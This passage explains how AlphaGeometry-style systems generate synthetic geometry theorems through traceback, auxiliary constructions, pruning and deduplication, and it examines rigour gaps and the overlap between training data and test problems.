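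The engine usually checks side conditions in a numerical drawing, using the figure's existing coordinates, instead of proving them. This is safer than reading an equality from a drawing. If three points clearly form a triangle, neither a small rounding error nor a slight movement of the points can put them on one line. But a condition that holds in one drawing may not hold in every figure that satisfies the premises, so a proof that relies on it may cover only figures with the same arrangement.

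The developers of Newclid, whose engine derives from AlphaGeometry's, found that random choices in the drawing can change the results of numerical checks, and therefore the proof. Newclid records the starting value of the random numbers so that users can reproduce a run. Trinh and colleagues, by contrast, describe DD and AR as deterministic processes that depend only on the premises.

### How rigorous are the proofs?

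Users of Lean, which doesn't let proofs rely on a drawing, raised these problems within days of AlphaGeometry's publication. Their discussion in the Lean chat began with Problem 2 of 2002, which asks for a proof that a point is the incentre of a triangle. Joseph Myers pointed out that the original problem requires a certain angle to be less than 120 degrees. Without that condition, the point could be an excentre, and a contestant who didn't use the condition could score at most 6 of the 7 marks. AlphaGeometry's translation omitted this condition. Floris van Doorn concluded that the logic seemed unsound, at least in the version AlphaGeometry used, and that this proof confused two configurations.

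Trieu Trinh, the first author of the AlphaGeometry paper, replied that the translated problem couldn't include the inequality, so it required only a proof that the point is either the incentre or an excentre. By his account, AlphaGeometry had proved a true but weaker statement than the one set in the contest. The engine's definitions make the two cases hard to separate because, as *Newclid* explains, the actions for an incentre and an excentre generate equivalent symbolic facts, and only the coordinates differ.

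Myers also noticed that the published proofs didn't seem to establish conditions such as two points being different or two lines not being parallel. When he wrote a proof of an IMO geometry problem in Lean, proving these conditions was most of the work. Julien Narboux, who joined the discussion a few days later, gave the example of the midpoint rule, which requires B and C to be different points because otherwise there is no line BC. Myers acknowledged that human contestants can often leave out such details because they are obvious, but not always. In Problem 6 of the 2023 IMO, a contestant could lose marks for failing to prove that six points were not all on one circle.

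Olšák understood AlphaGeometry to rely on the numerical drawing for the arrangement of points, as his own program did. AlphaGeometry's proofs therefore couldn't be translated directly into formal mathematics, though they weren't necessarily wrong. To formalize one in a system like Lean, someone would still have to prove each condition that the engine had taken from the drawing.

AlphaGeometry2's proofs can include many of these conditions explicitly, such as `sameclock` for two triangles with the same orientation, `noverlap` for two different points, and `lessthan` for one segment being shorter than another. The congruence test that uses two sides and an angle not between them needs `lessthan`, because those measurements alone can fit two different triangles. Chervonyi and colleagues also discard any generated drawing of an olympiad problem that violates the problem's conditions on the arrangement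 of points. GenesisGeo puts numerically obtained information in a separate block before each proof. Readers of either system's proofs can now find and check these conditions, although the engine has still only tested them on coordinates.

### An unproved step in a published proof

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues reported an error of another kind. AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 of 2020 uses a fact about the figure that it never proved. At step 9, the proof combines two equal pairs of angles, ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE. In terms of directions, these are

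s(PM) − s(PO) = s(NM) − s(NO)

s(DE) − s(DO) = s(NE) − s(NO).

The proof also has P, A and M on one line, and A, Z, D and E on another, so it may write AM for PM and AZ for DE. It then concludes that ∠(PO, AM) = ∠(DO, AZ), or

s(AM) − s(PO) = s(AZ) − s(DO).

This requires the right-hand sides of the first two equations to be equal, which is true only if NM and NE have the same direction, meaning that M, N and E lie on one line. The proof doesn't establish that, so Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25.

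The olympiad theorem is still true despite the gap, and two programs of this type, AlphaGeometry2 and GenesisGeo, have solved the problem. M, N and E may still be on one line. If AlphaGeometry's numerical check covered step 9, the three points must have been on a line in the drawing, because otherwise the step's conclusion would have failed the check. The engine may have used this fact without deriving it, or derived it and lost it when recording or printing the proof. Duan and colleagues suggest only that a programming mistake could be responsible.

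The error went unreported for almost two years. Trinh and colleagues had asked the coach of the US team, an experienced olympiad grader, to mark AlphaGeometry's solutions, but only for the 2000 and 2015 contests. The coach recommended full marks. Duan and colleagues responded to the error by having an IMO gold medallist check their system's proofs by hand.

### Consequences for the training data

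The same engine generated the proofs in AlphaGeometry's training data, so some of the 100 million may have similar gaps. Nobody appears to have measured how many. One flawed proof among 25 doesn't imply a 4% rate in the training data, because the sample is small and olympiad proofs are usually much longer than the generated ones, leaving more room for error.

A gap in a proof also doesn't make its conclusion false. In a figure with random coordinates, two unrelated angles will almost never be equal by chance. An equality that passes an accurate numerical check is therefore very likely to follow from the way the figure was built, even if the engine's argument for it is incomplete. The greater risk comes when the generator turns the equality into a theorem, because it keeps only the premises that the proof appears to use. If the engine failed to record that a step depended on some premise,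 the generator could drop that premise, and the theorem could be false without it. Rerunning the engine during pruning would catch some of these errors, but not those the engine repeated.

Occasional false theorems could make the language model's suggestions worse, but they would still do limited damage to the finished prover because the model only proposes points. An engine error during a proof search is more serious because the engine can then accept a conclusion it hasn't proved.

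## How does a derived fact become a theorem with an auxiliary construction?

When the symbolic engine stops, the generator has a random figure and a long list of facts about it, but no theorems. Each fact depends on only some of the premises. To turn a fact into a theorem, the generator has to find those premises, then separate the ones that belong in the statement from the ones that belong in the proof.

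The altitude figure from the previous two sections shows how this works if we change the order of construction. Suppose the sampler draws triangle ABC and places H where the perpendicular from B to AC meets the perpendicular from C to AB. It then adds D, where BH crosses AC, and E, where CH crosses AB. All six points are where they were before, but H no longer depends on D and E.

### The graph of derived facts

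The engine records each new fact's parents, the earlier facts it used to derive that fact. Trinh and colleagues describe the result as a directed acyclic graph, a network with arrows from parents to consequences. The arrows never form a loop, because the engine derives each fact only from facts it already has. Here is part of the graph for the altitude figure.

| No. | Fact | Parents |
|---|---|---|
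| 1 | BH ⟂ AC | premise |
| 2 | CH ⟂ AB | premise |
| 3 | D lies on AC | premise |
| 4 | D lies on BH | premise |
| 5 | E lies on AB | premise |
| 6 | E lies on CH | premise |
| 7 | ∠(DA, DH) = ∠(EA, EH) | 1 to 6 |
| 8 | A, H, D and E lie on a circle | 7 |
| 9 | ∠(DB, DC) = ∠(EB, EC) | 1 to 6 |
| 10 | B, C, D and E lie on a circle | 9 |
| 11 | ∠(AD, AH) = ∠(ED, EH) | 8 |
| 12 | ∠(BD, BC) = ∠(ED, EC) | 10 |
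| 13 | AH ⟂ BC | 1, 3, 4, 6, 11, 12 |

Facts 7 to 13 are the proof from the previous section, in which algebraic reasoning (AR) supplies the last step.

Traceback starts from one fact and follows the parents backwards until only premises are left. From fact 13 it goes to facts 11 and 12, through the two circles to facts 7 and 9, and from there to the premises. Fact 13 depends on premises 2 and 5 only indirectly, through facts 7 and 9.

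Trinh and colleagues write the result as a triple, (P, N, G(N)). The conclusion, N, is the chosen fact. The proof, G(N), is the part of the graph that traceback visits, and P is the set of premises where traceback ends. In the example, N is fact 13, P contains all six premises, and G(N) is the whole table. If the sampler had also drawn the midpoint of BC, no arrow would lead from that point's premises to fact 13, so the midpoint would not appear in the theorem. The generator runs traceback from every fact in the deduction closure, so one figure can give many theorems.

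### Finding the parents of a step

The engine can often reach a fact in several ways, and the choice affects the theorem. Suppose O is the centre of a circle through A, B and C, and the engine has three separate facts: OA = OB, OB = OC and OA = OC. If traceback derives OA = OC from the other two, the proof includes B unnecessarily, and B may end up as an auxiliary point. Trinh and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of parents at every step.

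Crisostomo explains that for most geometric rules, traceback simply returns the facts that matched the "if" part of the rule. Equalities are harder to trace because the engine attaches equal lengths to one node, and the node alone does not show which equalities the engine proved and which only follow from the others. The engine therefore also keeps a small graph of the proved equalities inside each node.

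Trinh and colleagues give an example with the equalities a = b, b = c, c = d and a = d. To explain why a equals d, traceback could use the first three equalities or only the last. It runs a breadth-first search, which tries all one-step paths, then all two-step paths, and so on, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. Here that path is the single equality a = d.

A path is not enough to explain why points lie on a common line, because each fact connects three points instead of two. Suppose the engine has proved that each of these triples lies on a line: ABC, ABD, ABE, CDF and DEF. One explanation of why C, D and E lie on a line uses the first three triples, which place these points on the line AB. A shorter one uses only CDF and DEF. Both contain D and F, and two different points determine a line, so C and E must lie on the line DF. Circles work the same way, except that each fact connects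 four points and it takes three shared points to show that two facts describe the same circle.

The engine has to find a low-weight set of such facts that links the target points, which is a version of the minimum spanning tree problem. The weight of a set is the size of a union, so anything two facts share counts only once, and the facts can't be weighted separately. Trinh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. They relate it to vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. AlphaGeometry uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The set it finds links the target points but may contain more facts than necessary.

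### Tracing an algebraic step

Gaussian elimination mixes the equations together, so its output does not show which of them a new equality needed. To find out, traceback assigns a whole-number weight to each original equation. The weighted equations must add up to the target, and the total size of the weights should be as small as possible. In symbols, the task is to

minimise Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ) subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = t,

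where A is the table of coefficients, t is the target's row of coefficients, and all the xᵢ and yᵢ are whole numbers of at least zero. The weight of equation i is xᵢ − yᵢ. Using two numbers allows negative weights while the sum still measures their size. The equations with non-zero weights are the parents. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a mixed-integer linear programming problem, for which standard solvers exist.

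The example from the previous section had three equations, a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, from which AR deduced b = d. The rows of the first two add up to 2d − 2b, so those two equations are enough. The target b − d, however, is minus one half of that sum, and one half is not a whole number. The target therefore has to be doubled first:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
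| −1 × first equation | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 × second equation | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum, 2b − 2d | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The third equation gets weight zero, so it isn't a parent of b = d, and neither is any premise that only the third equation depended on. AR can also derive d − c = c − e here, but that equality needs all three equations, with weights 1, 1 and 2 after doubling.

Whole-number weights avoid halving, which can confuse a line's direction with its perpendicular, as in the b = d example. Doubling the target brings the problem back, because whole-number weights then give only 2b = 2d, which must be halved to get b = d. Halving is safe for lengths and positions.

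The last step of the altitude proof needs no doubling. Traceback gives a weight of 1 to the equation for fact 11, −1 to the equation for fact 12, and 1 to the equation for the right angle between AC and BD.

AR's version of fact 11 uses AC in place of AD and CE in place of EH. These substitutions are allowed because D lies on AC and E lies on CH, which is why premises 3 and 6 are parents of fact 13. The engine must record such substitutions to produce a correct theorem.

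*Newclid* reports that the code for recording dependencies was scattered throughout AlphaGeometry's program. Its developers had to rebuild the dependency graph before they could print a reason for every step of a proof. Drawing the graph also revealed incorrect or superfluous connections. A superfluous connection gives a theorem a premise it doesn't need, which makes the theorem narrower but not false.

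Even with perfect records, choosing the fewest parents at each step doesn't guarantee the fewest premises overall. The same fact may follow from two parents that depend on ten premises or from three parents that depend on four. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a separate check that reruns the engine without some of the auxiliary points.

### Which points does the statement need?

Traceback alone would give the theorem that if facts 1 to 6 hold, then AH is perpendicular to BC. This theorem is useless for teaching a model to add points, because D and E are already in its statement.

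Trinh and colleagues find the auxiliary constructions by comparing two sets of premises. The first, P, contains the premises that the *proof* of the conclusion uses. The second contains the premises needed to construct the *objects* in the conclusion. They call the premises found only in the first set the dependency difference, and they move these from the statement into the proof.

The conclusion AH ⟂ BC names A, B, C and H. The first three are the corners of an arbitrary triangle. H was built from them with premises 1 and 2. Nothing in this construction involves D or E, so premises 3 to 6 are the dependency difference. The statement keeps only the first two premises:

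*In triangle ABC, BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. Prove that AH is perpendicular to BC.*

The proof now begins by adding D, where AC meets BH, and E, where AB meets CH.

Removing premises from a theorem can make it false, but premises 3 to 6 can be removed here because D and E put no condition on the other four points. Given any triangle and point H that satisfy the remaining premises, D and E can be drawn afterwards so that premises 3 to 6 hold. The sampler ensures this by adding points one at a time, since a new point never restricts the older ones. The exception is an auxiliary point defined as an intersection that doesn't always exist. For example, if two circles cross in the generator's drawing but not in every figure that fits the statement, the proof covers only the figures where they cross.

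What happens to D and E depends on which fact the generator chooses as the conclusion. The first fact below follows from premises 1 and 2 by subtraction.

| Conclusion | Premises its proof uses | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| ∠(AB, AC) = ∠(CH, BH) | 1 and 2 | absent from the theorem |
| B, C, D and E lie on a circle | 1 to 6 | part of the statement |
| AH ⟂ BC | 1 to 6 | auxiliary points in the proof |

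The same six points and conclusion can produce an example with or without auxiliary constructions, depending on the order in which the sampler constructs the points. In the earlier version of the figure, the sampler drew the feet D and E first and then placed H where BD and CE cross. H's construction uses D and E, so both stay in the statement and the proof needs no auxiliary point.

### The text the model learns from

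The generator writes each theorem in a compact notation in which `T` stands for perpendicular lines and `C` for points on one line. It also renames the points in alphabetical order. With the original letters kept, and without the markers that separate the parts, the altitude theorem looks like this:

| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | `a : ; b : ; c : ; h : T a b c h 00 T a c b h 01` | A, B and C are free points; AB ⟂ CH and AC ⟂ BH |
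| Conclusion | `? T a h b c` | prove AH ⟂ BC |
| Start of the proof | `d : C a c d 02 C b h d 03 ; e : C a b e 04 C c h e 05 ;` | D lies on AC and BH; E lies on AB and CH |

The numbers label the facts, and the deductions come after the auxiliary points. Because the construction of D comes right after the conclusion, the model learns to respond to a problem with an auxiliary point.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the method with both D and E as auxiliary points, which traceback returns for this proof, but the released version of AlphaGeometry proves the theorem with D alone. Triangles DBA and DCH both have a right angle at D, and their angles at A and H are equal because AB ⟂ CH and AC ⟂ BH. The triangles are therefore similar, so DB : DC = DA : DH. This makes triangles DBC and DAH similar too, and AH ⟂ BC follows from their equal angles. The check for superfluous points should therefore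 remove E from the example before the model trains on it.

Zhu and colleagues give an example that also shows the deductions, taken from the data for GenesisGeo, their reproduction of AlphaGeometry. D is a point on the line BC, and E lies on bisectors of the angles at A and D in triangle ABD. F and G are the feet of the perpendiculars from E to AB and BD, and the task is to prove that EF = EG. The proof adds H, the foot of the perpendicular from E to AD. Triangles AFE and AHE are similar and share the side AE, so EF = EH. Triangles DHE and DGE give EH = EG in the same way.

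C remains in that problem even though the conclusion does not mention it, because the generator used the line BC to place D. Each line of the proof gives a rule and the numbers of its parent facts. The last line, `cong f e g e [019] a00 [014] [018]`, means that fact 19, FE = GE, follows from facts 14 and 18. The text therefore contains all of G(N), with the arrows written as numbers.

The text leaves out the coordinates, however, and some constructions fit more than one point. Two circles usually cross twice, and "X lies on both circles" describes either crossing. *Newclid*'s developers found that this matters in AlphaGeometry's published solution to Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO. One auxiliary point is an intersection of two circles, and the program picked between the two intersections at random without recording its choice in the proof. With the other intersection, two steps of the written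 proof are false, and the developers confirmed that the engine would not have found a solution. A suggestion from the model can therefore be correct as text and still fail because the program draws the wrong intersection.

### "Auxiliary" depends on the engine

A point is auxiliary only if the engine needs it to prove the theorem. AlphaGeometry's original rules, listed as r00 to r42 in Newclid's documentation, do not include the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet at one point. When the engine receives only A, B, C and H, it stops without proving that AH ⟂ BC. After the model adds D, the engine finishes the proof in nine steps.

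Newclid's developers later added the altitude theorem as rule r43: if AB ⟂ CD and AC ⟂ BD, then AD ⟂ BC. With H in place of D, this is the theorem in the example, so an engine with r43 can prove it in one step without using either foot. GenesisGeo also has this theorem built in as a rule. A generator that used either engine and kept the shortest proof would classify this fact as pure deduction.

*Newclid* adds six such well-known theorems to the engine (r43 to r48), including the altitude theorem and the theorem that a triangle's three medians meet in one point. The additions made some proofs shorter, but the engine solved no new problem from IMO-AG-30. This small experiment suggests that the auxiliary points in olympiad proofs usually do more than replace a missing textbook theorem.

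Trinh and colleagues accept that, in principle, which auxiliary constructions are good depends on the engine that uses them. This is a reason to generate the training data with the same engine that later solves the problems. A model trained on a weaker engine's examples would sometimes suggest points that a stronger engine doesn't need, and it would have seen no examples of points that only the stronger engine's rules can use.

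### Choosing the question last

The generator never has to search for an auxiliary point. A solver given the altitude problem sees a triangle, a point H and two right angles, and has to pick D from dozens of possible constructions without knowing which will help. The generator adds D at random, the engine derives whatever it can, and the generator then chooses AH ⟂ BC as the statement to prove. By that time it already has a proof that uses D.

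In machine learning, a labelled example is a question paired with its correct answer. People usually have to supply the labels, which for olympiad geometry would mean solving the problems. Here the label comes from splitting a finished figure into the part needed to state the question and the part needed only for the proof. Calculus has a similar shortcut, since differentiating a random formula is routine and produces an integration problem with a known answer, although integrating the result from scratch may be hard.

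The method can't produce a theorem chosen in advance, only those that the random figure contains. A point becomes auxiliary only if it is needed to prove some conclusion but not to state it. The label also means only that the point worked in one proof, and a different point might have given a shorter one.

Researchers in theorem proving had already used the idea of choosing the goal after the work is done. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Aygün and colleagues that used hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever a failed attempt reached as if it had been the target. That system started from conjectures that people had selected, whereas AlphaGeometry's generator needs no target.

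The closest predecessor that Trinh and colleagues name is a 2021 prover by Firoiu and colleagues, which also trained a neural network purely on theorems from forward deduction. It explored depth-first, following one line of deduction as far as it would go. AlphaGeometry's engine explores breadth-first, applying every rule that fits before following up the new facts, so it tends to find short derivations of a fact before long ones. Trinh and colleagues consider breadth-first exploration necessary for finding minimal proofs and premises. They add that the earlier generator could not add new objects to a proof, whereas AlphaGeometry's does so by moving the dependency difference into the proof.

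### An unneeded premise in a 2004 olympiad problem

AlphaGeometry also runs traceback on the proofs it finds for real problems, and in Problem 1 of 2004 this revealed a premise that the proof didn't use. There, O is the midpoint of BC, the circle centered at O through B and C cuts AB at M and AC at N, and the bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The translated problem is to prove that P, the second point where circles BMR and CNR meet, lies on line BC. Trinh and colleagues report that this is true even if O isn't the midpoint of BC.

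A short argument shows why. M and N lie on a circle around O, so OM = ON, and every point on the bisector of angle MON is equally far from M and N. R is on this line and on the bisector of the angle at A. If AM and AN have different lengths, a standard theorem then places R on the circle through A, M and N. The rest follows from inscribed angles on three circles:

∠(PB, PR) = ∠(MB, MR) = ∠(NA, NR) = ∠(PC, PR).

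The first equality uses the circle BMR. The middle one uses the circle AMN and the fact that M lies on AB. The last uses the circle CNR, and NA can be replaced by NC there because N lies on AC. PB and PC therefore have the same direction, so P, B and C lie on one line. The argument uses OM = ON, but not the position of O on BC.

However, traceback can only drop whole premises, not weaken them. The translation includes the premises OM = OB and ON = OB. The argument relies only on their consequence, OM = ON, but traceback would keep both premises.

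The result is a more general solution only to the translated version of the olympiad problem, although Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* describes it as a more general solution to the problem itself. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem doesn't guarantee that P lies between B and C, as the original problem requires.

The triangle used earlier, with A at (5, 12), B at (0, 0) and C at (14, 0), shows the difference. If O is the midpoint of BC, then P is at (6.5, 0), on the side BC. Suppose O is instead at about (2.88, 5.30). The circle around O through B then cuts AB at about (4.62, 11.08), which is M, and cuts AC at two points, one of which, (8.6, 7.2), can serve as N. The bisectors meet at R = (5.5, 8), and the circles BMR and CNR meet again at P = (−4.5, 0). This point is on the line BC, as the general theorem requires, but outside the triangle.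 The translated conclusion therefore doesn't need the midpoint premise, but the contest's conclusion can fail without it.

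## What was thrown away, and what did the remaining theorems look like?

Traceback turns any derived fact into a theorem, even an uninteresting one. It can also leave unnecessary points in a proof, and processors that draw random figures will often find the same theorem again. Trinh and colleagues therefore removed the unnecessary points and repeated theorems. Of the roughly 500 million theorems, 100 million were distinct, and 9 million of those had an auxiliary point.

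Nearly a billion sets of premises gave only 500 million theorems, which is surprising because one figure can give many. The altitude figure had seven derived facts in the part of its graph shown earlier. Trinh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but many random figures may have had no consequences beyond their premises, or each processor may have deleted its own repeats before the count.

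### Pruning the auxiliary points

Pruning removes the unnecessary points that traceback leaves in a proof. Without it, Trinh and colleagues got many proofs with "vacuous" auxiliary constructions, which had little to do with the argument and could be left out. They wanted minimal proofs, from which nothing can be removed without losing the conclusion.

To find them, the generator reruns the engine without each possible subset of a proof's auxiliary points and keeps the smallest proof from all these trials. For the altitude theorem, with D and E as the feet of two altitudes, there are four cases:

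| Auxiliary points in the figure | Can the engine derive AH ⟂ BC? |
|---|---|
| D and E | yes |
| D only | yes |
| E only | yes |
| neither | no |

The generator therefore keeps one of the two points. If the engine had proved the theorem without either point, the theorem would have had no auxiliary points and become an example of pure deduction.

Training on points that contribute nothing would teach the model to propose more of them, which would waste runs of the engine. AlphaGeometry also prunes the proofs it finds for real problems.

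This method slows down quickly as the number of auxiliary points grows. A set of n points has 2ⁿ subsets, and the engine must run once for each except the full set, which is already known to work. Two points need three runs, ten need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million. At the original engine's average of 43 seconds per olympiad problem, 1,023 runs would take about 12 hours for a single theorem.

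### A faster method that may keep too many points

AlphaGeometry2's random figures are larger, so Chervonyi and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy one. Their program removes each point in turn, runs the engine, and puts the point back only if the conclusion no longer follows. This takes one run per point, so ten points need ten runs instead of 1,023.

The result may not be the smallest possible set. Suppose a conclusion follows from a point X alone, or from Y and Z together. If the program tries removing X first, it succeeds, because Y and Z are enough. It then can't remove Y or Z, so it ends with two auxiliary points when one would be enough. An exhaustive search would have found X. The greedy method guarantees only that no point can be dropped from the final set.

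Even that guarantee depends on monotonicity, which means that if a set of points is enough to prove the conclusion, any larger set containing it is enough too. The engine meets this condition in principle, because extra points only add facts. The program therefore needs to test each point only once. If the engine couldn't prove the conclusion without Y earlier, it still can't after the program removes other points, because it has fewer points to work with.

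However, the remaining points must also form a figure that the construction actions can build, and this requirement breaks monotonicity. Suppose M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of AM, and neither helps the proof. If the program tries to remove M first, it has to keep it, because N's construction uses M. It then removes N. M could now be removed too, but the program has already checked it.

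Chervonyi and colleagues solve this by going through the points in reverse-topological order. Points that no other point depends on come first, and the starting points of the figure come last. The program therefore reaches N before M and removes both.

Zhu and colleagues use the same procedure in GenesisGeo and save further time by grouping theorems. Many theorems from one figure have the same premises and candidate auxiliary points, and differ only in their conclusions. Each run of the engine computes a whole closure, so one run without a given point can show which theorems in the group require that point. Grouping accounts for the fivefold gain in pruning speed mentioned earlier.

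### Finding repeats

A theorem, like a single fact, can be written in many ways. The construction of D, which lies on AC and on BH, can be written in 72 ways, because the three points on each line can be listed in six orders and the two statements in two. Trinh and colleagues put every example into a canonical form by sorting the points within each statement and the statements within each step. All 72 versions then become the same text, so a program can find repeats by matching text.

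Four out of five examples were repeats. Random sampling makes repeats likely, since a theorem about a simple figure has many more chances to appear than one that needs twelve particular points. Deduplication therefore also changes the proportions of the corpus, because a theorem that the generator found a thousand times counts no more than one it found a single time.

Sorting doesn't catch everything. The altitude theorem takes two of a triangle's three perpendicular relations as premises and the third as its conclusion. There are three choices for the conclusion, and a geometer would regard them as one theorem with the corners renamed:

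| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| BH ⟂ AC, CH ⟂ AB | AH ⟂ BC |
| AH ⟂ BC, CH ⟂ AB | BH ⟂ AC |
| AH ⟂ BC, BH ⟂ AC | CH ⟂ AB |

Sorting leaves these as three different texts. Each version also has two mirror-image proofs, because either foot could serve as the auxiliary point. Trinh and colleagues give their two kinds of sorting only as examples, so they may have removed some of these variants by other means. If they didn't, the corpus contains fewer than 100 million theorems as a geometer would count them, but nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer.

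### Trivial theorems

Pruning and deduplication don't filter theorems by interest or difficulty, and Trinh and colleagues describe no other step that does. In the altitude figure, ∠(AB, AC) = ∠(CH, BH) follows from the two premises by a single subtraction. As long as its text is distinct, this theorem counts as one of the 100 million, just as one with a 200-step proof does.

Zhu and colleagues do filter the conclusions. Before traceback, GenesisGeo's generator discards every fact that matches a fixed list of patterns. Here are some of them:

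| Discarded conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| AB = AB | true of any segment |
| AB ∥ AC | means only that A, B and C lie on one line |
| AB : CD = 1 | means only that AB = CD |
| AB : CD = CD : AB | means only that AB = CD |
| AB : CD = EF : GH, where AB = CD | means only that EF = GH |
| ∠(AB, CD) = ∠(CD, AB) | reduces to AB ⟂ CD |
| ∠(AB, CD) = ∠(EF, GH), where AB ⟂ CD | means only that EF ⟂ GH |
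| triangle ABC is similar to itself | true of any triangle |

The patterns about ratios and angles matter most, because these predicates can restate a simpler fact in so many ways. If a figure has four equal segments, any of them can fill each of the four places in a ratio statement. All 4⁴ = 256 resulting statements are true, but none adds anything to the fact that the segments are equal. The list also excludes angle equalities that reduce to parallel lines or similar triangles.

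Another rule removes equivalent conclusions from the same figure. Two angle equalities count as one if each line in the first is parallel to the corresponding line in the second, and two ratio equalities count as one if the corresponding segments are equal. For example, if a figure contains a parallelogram ABCD, any angle equality involving line AB has an equivalent involving line CD. Sorting the letters wouldn't reveal this, because the two statements name different points.

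These rules remove disguised and repeated facts, but an easy theorem can still pass them. Some later work tries to measure difficulty directly. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment* (2026) describes a generator with AlphaGeometry as its engine. Its filter removes trivial and degenerate figures, then measures the complexity of the rest by the number of premises and proof steps. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules to score TongGeometry's problems for difficulty and suitability for olympiads, but used them to choose competition proposals.

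Proof length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Trinh and colleagues compared the lengths of AlphaGeometry's olympiad proofs with contestants' scores. The three solved problems with the lowest human scores needed the longest proofs. But among the easier problems, where contestants averaged more than 3.5 points out of 7, there was practically no correlation (−0.06). A filter based on length would probably favour some very hard theorems, but it could not reliably rank the moderate ones.

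### Mostly short proofs

Only about 0.05% of AlphaGeometry's synthetic proofs, or some 50,000, are longer than its average proof for a test problem. That average is about 50 steps, since Trinh and colleagues describe 200 steps as four times the average for olympiad theorems. They also write that many synthetic proofs have more than 200 steps, but these are all among the 50,000 and so make up less than 0.05% of the total.

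The longest synthetic proof has 247 steps and two auxiliary constructions. It is up to 30% longer than the proof of the hardest olympiad problem in the test set, which would therefore have around 190 steps. These are steps of the symbolic engine, which are often smaller than those a person would write.

A typical proof is also short, judging by the length of the training texts. More than 90% of them have fewer than 200 tokens, the units of text that the language model processes. Here a token is roughly one symbol, such as a predicate or a point's name. The statement of the altitude theorem and the construction of D take 42 tokens in the notation shown earlier. In GenesisGeo's similar format, a line deducing that two lengths are equal takes about 9 tokens, and one deducing that two angles are equal takes about 13. If AlphaGeometry's lines are about as long, 200 tokens leave room for roughly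 15 steps.

At the other extreme, the longest proofs were too long for the model, which could process at most 1,024 tokens at once. A 247-step proof at 9 tokens per step would already take more than 2,200. Trinh and colleagues don't say whether they shortened such proofs or left them out of training. Cutting off the ends would have done little harm, because the auxiliary points come at the beginning of the proof.

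Most of the 9 million theorems with auxiliary points probably need only one. Trinh and colleagues report nearly 10 million proof steps that construct auxiliary points. If that number covers all such steps, at most about a million of the theorems, or about 11%, can have more than one. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues report that about 90% of the problems in GenesisGeo need a single auxiliary point.

Random generators rarely produce theorems that need several auxiliary points. To get a theorem with three, the sampler has to draw three useful points in the same figure, and the proof must still need all of them after pruning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the number of training examples falls exponentially as the number of constructions rises. They say this may explain why TongGeometry's models still failed on problems that needed a series of related points.

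Few of AlphaGeometry's figures are symmetrical. Trinh and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets the corpus cover a wider range of figures. They don't say what proportion are symmetrical. In TongGeometry's corpus, 61% of the figures are.

### Did the corpus contain the test problems?

Trinh and colleagues searched the corpus for problems that people had written. They found none of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, but they did find nearly 20 from the collection in JGEX, an earlier geometry program with a similar construction language. That collection consists mainly of moderately difficult problems and well-known theorems. They conclude that the corpus covers a fair amount of common knowledge in geometry but only a small part of the more sophisticated theorems.

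The search is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised solutions to the 30 olympiad problems. If the search had found a match, the model could have recalled that problem's auxiliary points from its training, so solving it would have been weak evidence that the model could solve new problems. A match wouldn't have implied a leak, since the generator had no access to the olympiad problems.

However, a search for identical texts can miss a problem that is present in another form. If the generator produced the 2004 olympiad problem, it would leave out the unneeded midpoint premise, so the texts would differ even though a solution to the generated theorem also solves the translated olympiad problem. The texts can also differ if the generator builds the figure in another order or defines a point in another way.

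The search also can't measure how closely the training theorems resemble the 30 test problems, so it can't show how new those problems were to the model. The corpus might contain an olympiad figure with a different conclusion, or a lemma that supplies most of an olympiad proof. Human contestants also train on such related theorems as a normal part of learning geometry.

Finding none of the 30 is also weaker evidence about the corpus than it may appear. Nearly 20 problems would be about 9% of a collection the size of AlphaGeometry's JGEX test set, which has 231 problems. If each olympiad problem also had a 9% chance of appearing in the corpus, there would be about a 7% chance of finding none of the 30. The proof lengths are better evidence that olympiad-level theorems are rare, because a proof of average olympiad length would be among the longest 0.05% in the corpus.

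The overlap with JGEX complicates the results on that larger test set. AlphaGeometry solved 228 of the 231 problems (98.7%). The strongest alternative that Trinh and colleagues tested, which used the same engine with hand-written rules for adding points, solved 213 (92.2%). The gap of 15 problems is smaller than the number of test problems that were in the training data. Many of those shared problems may be easy ones that both programs solved, in which case the overlap hardly matters. Trinh and colleagues don't report scores without the shared problems, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

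### Larger figures and new kinds of theorem

For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues generated about 300 million theorems. These have up to twice as many points and premises as the original theorems, and their proofs have up to ten times as many steps. If the tenfold figure compares the longest proof in each set, the longest new proof has around 2,500 steps.

Chervonyi and colleagues also balanced the corpus for AlphaGeometry2. About half of its theorems have auxiliary points, compared with 9% in AlphaGeometry's data. Because the corpus is also three times as large, it has roughly 150 million such theorems, or 17 times as many as before. The kinds of conclusion, such as collinear points and equal ratios, are more evenly distributed too. Chervonyi and colleagues don't describe how they did the balancing, but they note that a faster engine makes it possible to generate more data and filter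 it more aggressively.

Some of the new theorems are locus theorems, which state that when one point moves, another point stays on a fixed line or circle, or that some distance or angle stays the same. The generator gets these from ordinary facts by recording, for each point X, the set P(X) of points that control its position.

Take a triangle ABC with O as the centre of the circle through its corners. The position of O depends on all three corners, so P(O) = {A, B, C}. The points B and C depend only on themselves. The engine knows that OB = OC. A is in P(O) but has no influence on B or C, so someone could move A while B and C stay where they are. O would move as well, but it would remain equally far from B and C. The generator can therefore turn OB = OC into a new theorem: when A moves, O moves along a fixed line. (The line is the perpendicular bisector of BC.)

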